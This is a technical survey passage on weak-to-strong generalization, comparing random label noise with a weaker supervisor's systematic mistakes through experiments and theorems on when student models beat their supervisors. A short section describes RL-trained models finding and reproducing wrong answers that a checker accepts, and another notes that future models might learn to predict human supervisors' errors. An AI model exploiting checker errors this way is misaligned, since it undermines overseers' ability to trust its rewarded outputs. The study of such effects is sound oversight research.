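The same approach can work with many labelers. Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, consider a crowd in which most workers may be adversarial and the others' labels have Massart noise. They show that a student can still learn threshold functions if it has limited access to a trusted source that always gives the correct label. The student needs far fewer labels if it can also ask workers to compare two inputs, which is often easier than labeling either one.

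### Typical supervisors and typical students

The two-target argument rules out a guarantee. It doesn't show that a typical student fails to beat its supervisor, because it assumes the supervisor's mistakes are as confusing as possible for one particular pair of targets.

Suppose a grader tosses a weighted coin once for every possible sugar reading, measured to many decimal places, to choose which 10% it will always mislabel. This grader is a fixed function whose flip rate on each reading is 0 or 1, just like the strict grader. But a student that never sees the same reading twice can't distinguish its labels from randomly flipped ones, so the student can get arbitrarily close to the target. Knowing only that g is fixed and errs on 10% of inputs, we can't tell whether it is this grader or the strict one.

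A student may also have reasons other than the labels to favor one target. If nine packing houses in ten use a mark of 60 and the other one uses 80, a student that always returns 60 has an average error of 2%, compared with 10% for the grader. It still does worse than the grader at one house in ten, so this doesn't contradict the limit. The grader's labels are the same for both marks, so the student's advantage comes entirely from what it knew beforehand.

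For a large language model, that prior knowledge would have to come from pretraining. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which the student has its original training data as well as the weak labels. The original data contain the right ways of answering, but in the wrong proportions for the new task. The weak labels come from the new task but are biased. In this model, neither source alone is enough to recover the target. Together they contain enough information for the student to recover it and so beat its supervisor, but simply training on both leaves an error that more data can't remove. A method that treats the two biases separately does recover the target, though Somerstep and colleagues describe it as idealized and possibly impractical.

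The choice of student matters too. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives an example in which very coarse rules label some texts and leave the others unlabeled. A student that looks only at which words occur can match these labels perfectly, in which case it repeats the rules' mistakes on the texts they cover and learns nothing useful about the rest.

Even with the same kind of supervisor, the result can also depend on how many weak labels the student sees and how long it trains. In an experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a weak model trained on 5,000 correct labels supervised a stronger one. With 75 weak labels, the student fitted all of them, and its accuracy on new examples stayed close to the supervisor's. With 2,000, it eventually became more accurate than the supervisor. With 20,000, it generalized well early, then got worse as training continued.

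## Do a weaker model's mistakes behave like random noise?

The grader who tossed one coin for every possible sugar reading was a fixed supervisor whose mistakes looked random to the student. A fixed supervisor's mistakes look random in this way if, among inputs with the same true label, they are independent of everything the student can use to classify the input. The student then sees labels flipped at random, with one rate for each true label.

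### When one view of the data labels another

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) proves a theorem about a case in which this condition holds. Blum and Mitchell wanted to find the home pages of university courses using very few labeled examples. We can recognize such a page from its own text or from the words in the links that point to it. They call these two views of the page and assume that either one is enough to classify it correctly. They also assume that the views are independent among pages with the same true label, so once we know that a page is a course page, its text gives no further information about the words in the links to it.

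A crude rule for the text can then supervise a student that sees only the links. Suppose the rule labels a page "course" if it contains the word "handouts", with these results on 1,000 pages:

| True label | Pages | Labeled "course" | Labeled "other" | Share mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 200 | 50 | 150 | α = 75% |
| Other | 800 | 50 | 750 | β = 6.25% |

The rule has an error of 20%, no better than labeling every page "other". But by the independence assumption, the links to a course page have the same distribution whether or not the page mentions handouts. For a student that sees only the links, every course page therefore has a 75% chance of a wrong label and every "other" page a 6.25% chance, regardless of its links.

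ERM would fail on these labels. The correct hypothesis disagrees with 200 of them, and the hypothesis that no page is a course page disagrees with only 100. The student can fix this by making the two rates equal. It changes each "other" label to "course" with probability

(α − β)/(1 + α − β) = 0.6875/1.6875 = 40.7%.

A course page now has a wrong label with probability 75% × 59.3% = 44.4%, and any other page with probability 6.25% + 93.75% × 40.7% = 44.4%. These are ordinary random flips at a rate of α/(1 + α − β), which is below 1/2 exactly when

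α + β < 1.

One of the two rates may therefore be far above 1/2. The condition only requires the rule to label course pages "course" more often (25% of the time here) than it does other pages (6.25%). At a flip rate of 44.4%, the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² in the sample bounds is 81, but the rule can label for free as many pages as the student needs.

Blum and Mitchell conclude that if the class of rules for the second view can be learned efficiently from randomly flipped labels, the student can reach any desired accuracy from unlabeled pages and a weak rule for the first view. The weak rule has to label a non-negligible share of pages positive, and its positive label has to make a page more likely to be positive by a non-negligible amount. In the example, the chance rises from 20% to 50%.

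The independence assumption is very strong, and Blum and Mitchell remark that their theorem makes the assumption look less plausible. Under it, the unlabeled pages alone rule out all but four answers: the correct classification, its exact opposite, "all course" and "all other". The weak rule is needed only to choose among these four. If the assumption fails, the student may learn the rule's mistakes. Suppose links to pages with handouts usually contain the words "lecture notes", whether or not the page belongs to a course. The student can then predict the weak rule's labels from the links, and it will learn to find pages with handouts instead of course pages.

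Blum and Mitchell tested the idea on 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments. They trained one classifier on page text and one on links, starting with 12 labeled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labeled the pages it was most confident about and added them to a shared training set. The text classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, the link classifier's from 12.4% to 11.6%, and the combined classifier's from 11.1% to 5.0%. Each classifier trained on its own labels as well as the other's, so this wasn't a clean test of the theorem, and Blum and Mitchell say further experiments are needed to explain the pattern.

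The condition on the two rates also appears in recent work on reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and a checker rewards each with 1 or 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) randomly gave a reward of 1 to 10% of wrong answers and a reward of 0 to 20% of right ones. One of its corrections replaces each reward r with (r − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.2), which averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. This correction works only if the two rates add up to less than 1. On a set of mathematics benchmarks, models trained with the correction did better on average than models trained without it, and came close to models trained on correct rewards. The flips were artificial and designed to be independent of the answers' content.

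### Labels sampled from a supervisor's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and we can get a label by sampling one answer according to these probabilities. The labels then contain real randomness, even though the model is fixed.

Suppose we sample labels from a supervisor that gives the right answer with probability above 1/2 at every input. These labels have Massart noise, so with enough of them a student can get arbitrarily close to the target. The student can become more accurate than the labels it was trained on, but only by removing the sampling noise. It learns nothing that the supervisor lacked, because taking the supervisor's most likely answer at each input would already have given perfect labels.

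If the right answer is sometimes the less likely one, the student inherits those mistakes. For example, suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions as follows:

| Share of questions | Probability of the right answer | Sampled labels that are wrong | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 20% | Right |
| 10% | 30% | 70% | Wrong |

The sampled labels have an error of 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 25%. The rule that disagrees with them least is to always give the supervisor's most likely answer, which has an error of 10%. A student that can represent this rule will approach it as the number of labels grows. Its error will then approach 15 percentage points below that of its training labels, but will only match that of the supervisor's most likely answers, so a fair test should compare the student with those answers.

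Burns and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in their weak-to-strong experiments. They trained the student on the weak model's most likely move for chess and on the weak model's probabilities for language tasks. In a separate experiment, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that the student could copy exactly. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

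### Early experiments with random labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that image classifiers can learn from data in which most labels are wrong. They mixed correctly labeled images with randomly labeled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

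The correct label is still the most common one. Of the 101 labels in the MNIST example, about 11 are right, because a random digit is right one time in ten. The other 90 are spread over nine wrong digits, about ten for each. That difference is enough to learn from if the training set is large enough. To reach 90% accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

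They also made some wrong digits more common than others, which did little harm until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved the corresponding limit for uniform flips in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. With K classes, suitable networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the flip rate is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits that limit is 90%, just above the 89% in the MNIST example.

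In all of these experiments, the wrong labels could depend on the true class but not on the image. The experiments therefore show that ordinary training can average out random flips in practice, but they provide little evidence about a supervisor that mislabels particular kinds of image.

Accuracy can fall much further when wrong labels follow a pattern. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with equal numbers of correct and incorrect labels. Accuracy was 85.35% with unstructured errors and 40.72% with structured ones. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 61.65% and 33.39%, respectively. The pattern was artificial here too, and when half the labels are wrong, a consistent wrong label can become as common as the right one.

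### How much of the gap do strong students recover?

Burns and colleagues used real supervisors in their experiments. They took models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude, and fine-tuned them to answer yes-or-no questions made from 22 language datasets, find the best move in chess puzzles, and predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer (reward modeling).

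They report results as performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)/(ceiling − supervisor's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after fine-tuning on correct labels. For example, they also used AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, to supervise a classifier built on a much better image model. This student reached 64.2%, and its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3 = 41.5%.

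A student that copies its supervisor has a PGR of 0%. If the supervisor's mistakes were random flips, PGR should approach 100% as the number of labels grows.

| Task | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some small gaps between the models | PGR falls |
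| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

Students therefore outperform their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by much less than they could have if the mistakes had been random and there had been plenty of labels.

We can also test for random flips by checking how often the student agrees with its supervisor on fresh inputs. Under random flips or Massart noise, the target disagrees with the labels least often, so apart from sampling error, the student can't agree with the supervisor more often than the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues found that the student's agreement was often noticeably higher than this limit, so the supervisor's mistakes fit neither kind of noise. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 80%, the two must share a wrong answer on at least 10%.

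The students didn't copy every mistake, however, and larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since larger models have more capacity to fit the labels.

When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy typically rose and then fell during training, sometimes before the student had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. A more practical remedy was to add a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly by making the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.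 It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size.

### Mistakes that are easy or hard to copy

Burns and colleagues varied the kind of mistake a supervisor made while keeping its accuracy the same, to find out why students copy some mistakes and not others. In one experiment, both models were linear classifiers that answered science questions using features from a larger language model. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. Trained on the supervisor's labels, the student was little more accurate than the supervisor. When Burns and colleagues instead trained it on correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student was much more accurate than those labels.

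Another experiment started with correct labels for each language dataset and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's error rate. The flips were either random, on the longest texts, on the shortest texts, or chosen by how confident the strong model was. Results varied widely between these kinds of error. Students quickly learned to reproduce the mistakes on the longest texts, since length is easy to detect. Accuracy often kept improving throughout training with random flips, whereas with labels from a real weak model it often improved at first, before the student began to learn the weak model's mistakes.

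In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence giving the supervisor's answer, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term. Burns and colleagues worry that their results may be too optimistic, because future models may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes the same point with a theoretical example for linear students and squared error. Two supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 if the largest part of its supervisor's error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 if it lies inside. The paper also gives an example in which the same predictions are compatible with two different targets. The student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's under one target and 3 lower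 under the other.

### Real mistakes against random flips at the same rate

In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) compared real mistakes with random flips. Their supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to text descriptions. They used its labels, plus a small number of correct ones, to train image classifiers on three tasks: detecting cancer in tissue samples, identifying skin lesions, and finding disease in chest X-rays. They then repeated the training with labels made by randomly flipping correct ones at BiomedCLIP's error rate.

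The table shows each student's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. When there are several classes, the AUC is averaged over them. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Error rate of the weak labels | Weak labels | Correct labels | AUC with BiomedCLIP's mistakes | AUC with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 27.2% | 50,000 | 10 | 0.844 | 0.946 |
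| Tissue samples | 27.2% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions | 20.5% | 5,000 | 10 | 0.593 | 0.782 |
| Skin lesions | 20.5% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.738 | 0.813 |
| Chest X-rays | 28.3% | 5,000 | 50 | 0.621 | 0.588 |
| Chest X-rays | 28.3% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.627 | 0.600 |

The tissue samples are the cleanest comparison, because BiomedCLIP answered the same yes-or-no question that the student had to learn. A student trained on randomly flipped labels came much closer to the truth than its labels did, but one trained on labels with BiomedCLIP's own mistakes stayed close to BiomedCLIP's AUC of 0.84. A larger student didn't help much. Six networks with between 8 and 89 million parameters, trained mostly on weak labels, all had AUCs between 0.841 and 0.865.

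For the skin lesions, Xu and colleagues asked BiomedCLIP only whether a lesion was malignant, and used the answer for eight different diagnoses. Part of the large gap therefore comes from asking too coarse a question.

The question was just as coarse for the X-rays, but there BiomedCLIP's labels were better than random flips. Most of the diseases are rare, so random flips create many more false positives than there are true cases. Suppose 100 of 5,000 X-rays show a certain disease. After random flips at 28.3%, about 72 of them still have a positive label, but so do about 1,390 of the healthy ones, so only one positive label in twenty is right. The two error rates add up to 56.6%, so a student could still recover the truth with enough labels, but 5,000 are too few. BiomedCLIP at least tends to pick out patients who are ill when it labels X-rays "abnormal". For consolidation (fluid filling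 part of the lung), the AUC at 100 correct labels was 0.752 with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.534 with random flips.

Real mistakes can therefore be less harmful than random flips when labels are scarce, although random flips are less harmful once there are enough labels. Xu and colleagues also found that the weak labels helped only while correct labels were scarce. For the tissue samples, 10 correct labels alone gave an AUC of 0.579, and adding 50,000 weak labels raised it to 0.846. With 5,000 correct labels, the same addition lowered it from 0.970 to 0.874. They suggest adding weak labels only if a student trained on the correct ones alone does worse than the supervisor on a small validation set. In 39 of 42 cases, this rule correctly predicted whether weak labels would help.

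These students were much smaller than their supervisor and had been pretrained on everyday photographs. Unlike the strong students in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, they had little relevant knowledge for correcting their supervisor's mistakes, because BiomedCLIP was labeling medical images.

A student's own mistakes may be particularly hard for it to filter out. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained a model on problems with numbers of up to 10 digits, then let it label longer problems and train on its own answers. In one test with 19-digit problems, the model did worse after training on its own labels than after training on correct labels with some replaced at random, though the two sets were about equally accurate.

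### When the student can seek out the mistakes

In the experiments so far, the student had no influence on which inputs the supervisor labeled. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the answers that the checker judges. If the student finds a kind of wrong answer that the checker accepts, it can produce more answers of that kind, so a mistake the checker rarely made can become common.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by building various errors into a checker and training two language models with it. Random errors delayed training but barely changed the models' final accuracy. The same was true when the checker consistently rejected certain right answers, such as all those in English. When it consistently accepted certain wrong answers, training stalled or accuracy collapsed, depending on what triggered the error.

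*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that the harm depends less on how often the checker errs than on whether the student can find and reproduce the errors. It describes the evidence as strong in a few settings and thin elsewhere. It also notes that random errors lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed and a penalty keeps the student close to its starting point, though the size of the drop varies a lot between models.

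### Do supervisor and student make the same mistakes?

If students inherit the mistakes that they find easy to copy, it should matter how similar the two models' mistakes are before training. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement we would expect by chance:

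similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.)

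Goel and colleagues paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks used by Burns and colleagues. Students improved more on tasks where their mistakes had been less similar to the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but shrank to −0.35 after adjusting for the two models' difference in accuracy. They point out that this doesn't establish causation, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

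The students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the strong model could answer after training on correct labels. They repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%. They also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the strong model trained on correct labels got wrong, so they picked up some knowledge that training on correct labels hadn't brought out.

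Mistakes are also far from independent across language models in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies.

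Shared mistakes limit the gain from asking several models. If 15 models each answered 80% of questions correctly and erred independently, their majority would be right on 99.6% of yes-or-no questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

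Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for chance, and they warn that this could reduce what models gain from training on each other's labels. This is only indirect evidence about weak supervisors, though, because the study compared models of similar ability. A weak supervisor and a much stronger student may still make different mistakes.

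## How do proofs that students beat weaker teachers avoid the worst case?

In the two-target argument, the supervisor gives the same labels whichever target is correct, so any gain for the student on one target comes with at least as large a loss on the other. Several theorems proved since the experiments by Burns and colleagues nevertheless guarantee that a student beats its supervisor. The argument doesn't apply to them because they assume something about the target or the supervisor's mistakes that can't be inferred from the labels, or because they measure error differently.

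### When the student can't reproduce the mistakes

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study regression, where labels are numbers instead of categories. For example, the packing house may want to predict a melon's sugar reading itself. The error of a rule is then the average squared difference between its predictions and the target. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. With enough labels,

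student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The theorem allows the supervisor to be any function, but it assumes that the student's class contains the target and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. For instance, the class is convex if fine-tuning changes only the last layer of a neural network, because the student then chooses among all weighted sums of a fixed set of features.

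Suppose every melon in a field has a sugar reading of 60. The supervisor predicts 62 for green melons and 68 for yellow ones, and half the melons are green. The student cannot use color, so it learns the average prediction, 65. The supervisor's error is (2² + 8²)/2 = 34, the student's is 5² = 25, and the misfit is 3² = 9. The student removes the part of the error that depends on color but keeps the average overestimate of five points.

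The proof treats functions as points, where the squared distance between two functions is their average squared difference. Let f be the target, g the supervisor and s the trained student.

1. Training picks the point s in the class that is closest to g.
2. The class is convex and contains f, so the student could move a small fraction t of the way from s towards f without leaving it. This can't bring it closer to g.
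3. The move changes the squared distance to g by −2t · average[(g − s)(f − s)] + t² · average[(f − s)²]. For small t the first term dominates, so average[(g − s)(f − s)] can't be positive.
4. Since g − f = (g − s) − (f − s), the supervisor's error equals the misfit plus the student's error minus 2 · average[(g − s)(f − s)]. It is therefore at least the misfit plus the student's error.

If the supervisor g is in the student's class, the function in that class closest to g is g itself. The student therefore copies the supervisor, the misfit is zero, and the theorem guarantees no improvement.

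Two targets can still share the same labels, but the guarantee holds for both. Suppose "ripe" is +1 and "unripe" is −1, and two targets disagree on 20% of melons. The supervisor follows one target on half of these melons and the other target on the rest. If the student has to give all the disputed melons the same number between −1 and 1, it answers 0. For either target, the supervisor is wrong on 10% of melons, with a squared error of 2² = 4 on each, so its overall error is 0.4. The student is off by 1 on 20% of melons, so its error is 0.2. The misfit is also 0.2, as the theorem requires. Hedging lowers the student's squared error, but not the number of melons it mislabels. If we turn its 0 into a label by tossing a fair coin, it mislabels 10% of melons on average, as many as the supervisor.

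*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other losses, including cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy also scores probabilities, so a student can improve on it without getting fewer labels wrong. When the student's model class isn't convex, the paper lets the student average the predictions of k models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

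The guarantee weakens quickly when its assumptions hold only approximately. If the best rule in the class has an error of ε instead of zero, Charikar and colleagues' bound gains a term of order √ε. The terms for a finite sample shrink only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so reducing them to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many labels. In one test, Charikar and colleagues used each of eight small models to supervise a larger one that predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The students' errors ranged from about 1.07 to 1.24, and each was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit, by between 0.04 and 0.17. The supervisor's error minus the misfit was still useful for choosing a supervisor, because the student with the smallest value also had the smallest error. Computing it requires some correct labels to measure the supervisor's true error.

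A large misfit alone doesn't show that the student has improved. Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models in a simulation, so that the supervisor was nearly perfect and the student couldn't represent the target. The misfit then matched the student's loss instead of its gain. The same reversal happened without a swap when pretraining data was scarce, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one.

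A small misfit, meaning little disagreement between student and supervisor, limits how much the student can gain. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a loss on predicted probabilities, the student's error can be lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. Training minimizes the misfit, so the more closely the student matches the supervisor, the less it can improve on it.

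### When wrongly labeled inputs have correctly labeled neighbors

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan, argues that theories of label noise don't capture what happens in classification when one model trains on another's labels. A fixed supervisor's mistakes aren't random flips, and its flip rates alone can't explain why one student repeats the mistakes and another corrects them. For example, suppose a student trains on coarse rules that mislabel a share α of the inputs they cover. In a simple case, an earlier bound on the student's error on those inputs is 4α(1 − α). For α = 11% this is 39%, so the bound can't account for a student that does better than the rules.

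Their own theorem uses similar inputs, or neighbors, such as a film review and its paraphrases. A student is robust if it gives neighbors the same label. Suppose a wrongly labeled review has many correctly labeled neighbors. A robust student that copied the wrong label would also have to give it to the neighbors, contradicting their training labels. It can fit the training labels better overall by labeling the first review correctly.

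To make this precise, take all the inputs that have a particular true label, and suppose the supervisor mislabels a share α of them. Now take any hypothesis in the student's class and look at the correctly labeled inputs on which it is right and robust. If they are a share u of all the correctly labeled inputs, their neighbors must include at least a share c · u of the wrongly labeled ones. This condition is called expansion, and a larger c means that the two groups are more closely connected. (It only has to hold when u is above a certain minimum.)

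For a student that is robust everywhere, the rest is counting. Let b be the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student corrects. Each correction counts as a disagreement with the labels but not as a true error, and with two possible labels, each copied mistake counts the other way round. So

true error = disagreement + α(1 − 2b).

The student is right on a share u of the correctly labeled inputs. By robustness, it is also right on their neighbors, so b is at least c · u. If the student fits the labels well enough, u must be at least 3/4, which gives

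true error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 3c/2).

The full theorem adds a term for inputs on which the student isn't robust. Without expansion, we would know only that the true error is at most the disagreement plus α.

We can apply the condition to two graders who each mislabel a fixed 10% of melons. We call two melons neighbors if their readings differ by at most one point.

- **The grader who tossed a coin for every possible reading.** The wrong labels are scattered among correct ones, so any stretch of the scale that contains a large share of the correctly labeled melons also contains about the same share of the wrongly labeled ones. Expansion holds with c close to 1.
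- **The grader who calls melons ripe from 70 upward.** If the true mark is 60, the ripe melons with wrong labels read between 60 and 70. A student with a threshold of 80 is right on the melons above 80, but none of these has a neighbor between 60 and 70, so expansion fails. It also fails if the mark is 80, since a student with a threshold of 60 is then right on the melons below 60, and these have no neighbors between 70 and 80.

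The assumption therefore excludes the second grader, whose labels fit two marks equally well, whichever mark is correct.

Lang and colleagues checked the condition on film reviews. Their supervisor was a rule that labeled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it contained "horrible" more often, and left it unlabeled if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. The table covers the reviews that the rule labeled. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

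| True opinion | Rule's error | Measured expansion c | Student's disagreement with the rule | Bound on student's true error | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

(The bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the theorem.)

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was high, and did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. A second theorem covers unlabeled inputs that have enough labeled neighbors. On reviews the rule left unlabeled, the student erred on 16% of negative and 29% of positive ones. Blum and Mitchell's theorem about two independent views of a web page is a special case of this second theorem, with c = 1.

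Earlier theorems of this kind mostly required the student to give nearly every input the same label as all of its neighbors. Lang and colleagues also prove versions for students that give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbors, which is more realistic for neural networks. The measured values of c are less certain than the theorem because finding the worst case over all hypotheses is intractable. Lang and colleagues searched for it by training the student on many different samples, so the true c may be lower. The check also requires correct labels, to determine which inputs the rule got wrong.

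### A supervisor barely better than guessing

In both of these results, the student improves because it can't easily reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, instead consider a student that could reproduce its supervisor exactly and that fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Benign overfitting means that a model predicts well on new inputs despite fitting its training data perfectly.

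In Wu and Sahai's model, each input consists of a huge number of independent measurements that follow bell curves, and the sign of one of them determines the true label. Both the student and the supervisor classify inputs by a weighted sum of the measurements. Each uses the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the training labels exactly. This favors measurements that vary a lot, since a small weight on them has a large effect. The measurement that determines the label is one of a few that vary more than the rest, and it stands out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's. Wu and Sahai take this difference to represent better pretraining.

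All the sizes in the model are powers of n, the number of correct labels on which the supervisor trains. For one choice of powers that satisfies the theorem's conditions, n = 1,000 gives the following sizes:

| | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Number of measurements | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Measurements that stand out | 4 | 4 |
| Their variance relative to the others | 8 times | 63 times |

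As n grows with these powers fixed, the supervisor's error tends to 50%. The student's error also tends to 50% if the number of weak labels it sees grows more slowly than n^1.3, which is about 8,000 for n = 1,000. If the number grows faster, the student's error tends to zero. In this example, the theorem applies up to n^1.4 labels, or about 16,000. These numbers illustrate growth rates and aren't predictions for a particular experiment. In simulations with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping.

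The proof splits the student's weighted sum into the part that comes from the decisive measurement and the part that comes from everything else, which acts as independent noise. If λ is the ratio of the first part to the second, the student's accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π,

which is 53% for λ = 0.1, 75% for λ = 1 and 97% for λ = 10. The supervisor has given a little weight to the decisive measurement and spread the rest over a very large number of irrelevant ones. With enough weak labels, the student detects the faint connection to the decisive measurement, because this measurement stands out in its features. The supervisor's other weights are spread so thinly that the same labels reveal almost nothing about them.

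The student's success depends on the assumption that the target is one of the measurements that stand out. The supervisor's own rule is also a weighted sum that the student can represent. If that rule were the target, the student would receive the same labels and learn the same hypothesis, but the supervisor would be perfect and the student's accuracy would be close to chance.

Wu and Sahai expect that a student trained by gradient descent would begin to copy its supervisor once the labels greatly outnumber the measurements. They expect this to happen earlier if the supervisor's mistakes follow a direction that stands out moderately in the student's features. The result also requires the student to have better features than its supervisor. If the student had the same features as a supervisor that was close to guessing, its error would tend to 50% too.

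### When the student stops before it has copied everything

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can beat its supervisor without pretraining. Both models are two-layer neural networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the second. The student is stronger only because it has many more neurons. The supervisor trains on the true labels and finds the best weights for its limited set of neurons, and the student then trains on the supervisor's outputs.

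To see what the student can gain, suppose the target is scaled so that its average square is 1. Always predicting zero then has an error of 100%. Suppose also that the supervisor's error is 10%. Because its weights are the best possible, its output is 0.9 times the target plus a spurious remainder that is uncorrelated with the target and has an average square of 0.09. The missing tenth of the target contributes 0.1² = 1% to the error, and the remainder contributes 9%.

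The student starts with its weights at zero and adjusts them gradually. It learns broad, simple patterns first and intricate ones much later. If the target is simple and much of the remainder is intricate, then at some point the student has learned almost all of the target and hardly any of the remainder, and its error is close to 1%. If training continues indefinitely, the student learns the remainder too, and its error rises back to 10%.

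The student can't get much below 1%, because this kind of training can only shrink the patterns in the supervisor's output and never enlarges them. The missing tenth of the target stays missing. Medvedev and colleagues prove that, in general, the student's error can at best scale as the square of the supervisor's. The reason is simplest to see in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026), which derives approximate formulas for both errors in large networks. Suppose the target consists of several patterns with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be the fractions of them that the supervisor misses on average. Then

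supervisor's error = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

student's error ≥ w₁φ₁² + w₂φ₂² + … ≥ (supervisor's error)².

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

If the supervisor's error is 1%, the student's could therefore fall to 0.01%, but if it is 90%, the student's is at least 81%. This is compatible with Wu and Sahai's result, in which the student succeeds with a supervisor that is close to guessing, because they measure classification mistakes rather than squared error. A student whose output is exactly a tenth of the target for every input has a squared error of 81%, but the output always has the right sign, so the student would make no mistakes as a classifier.

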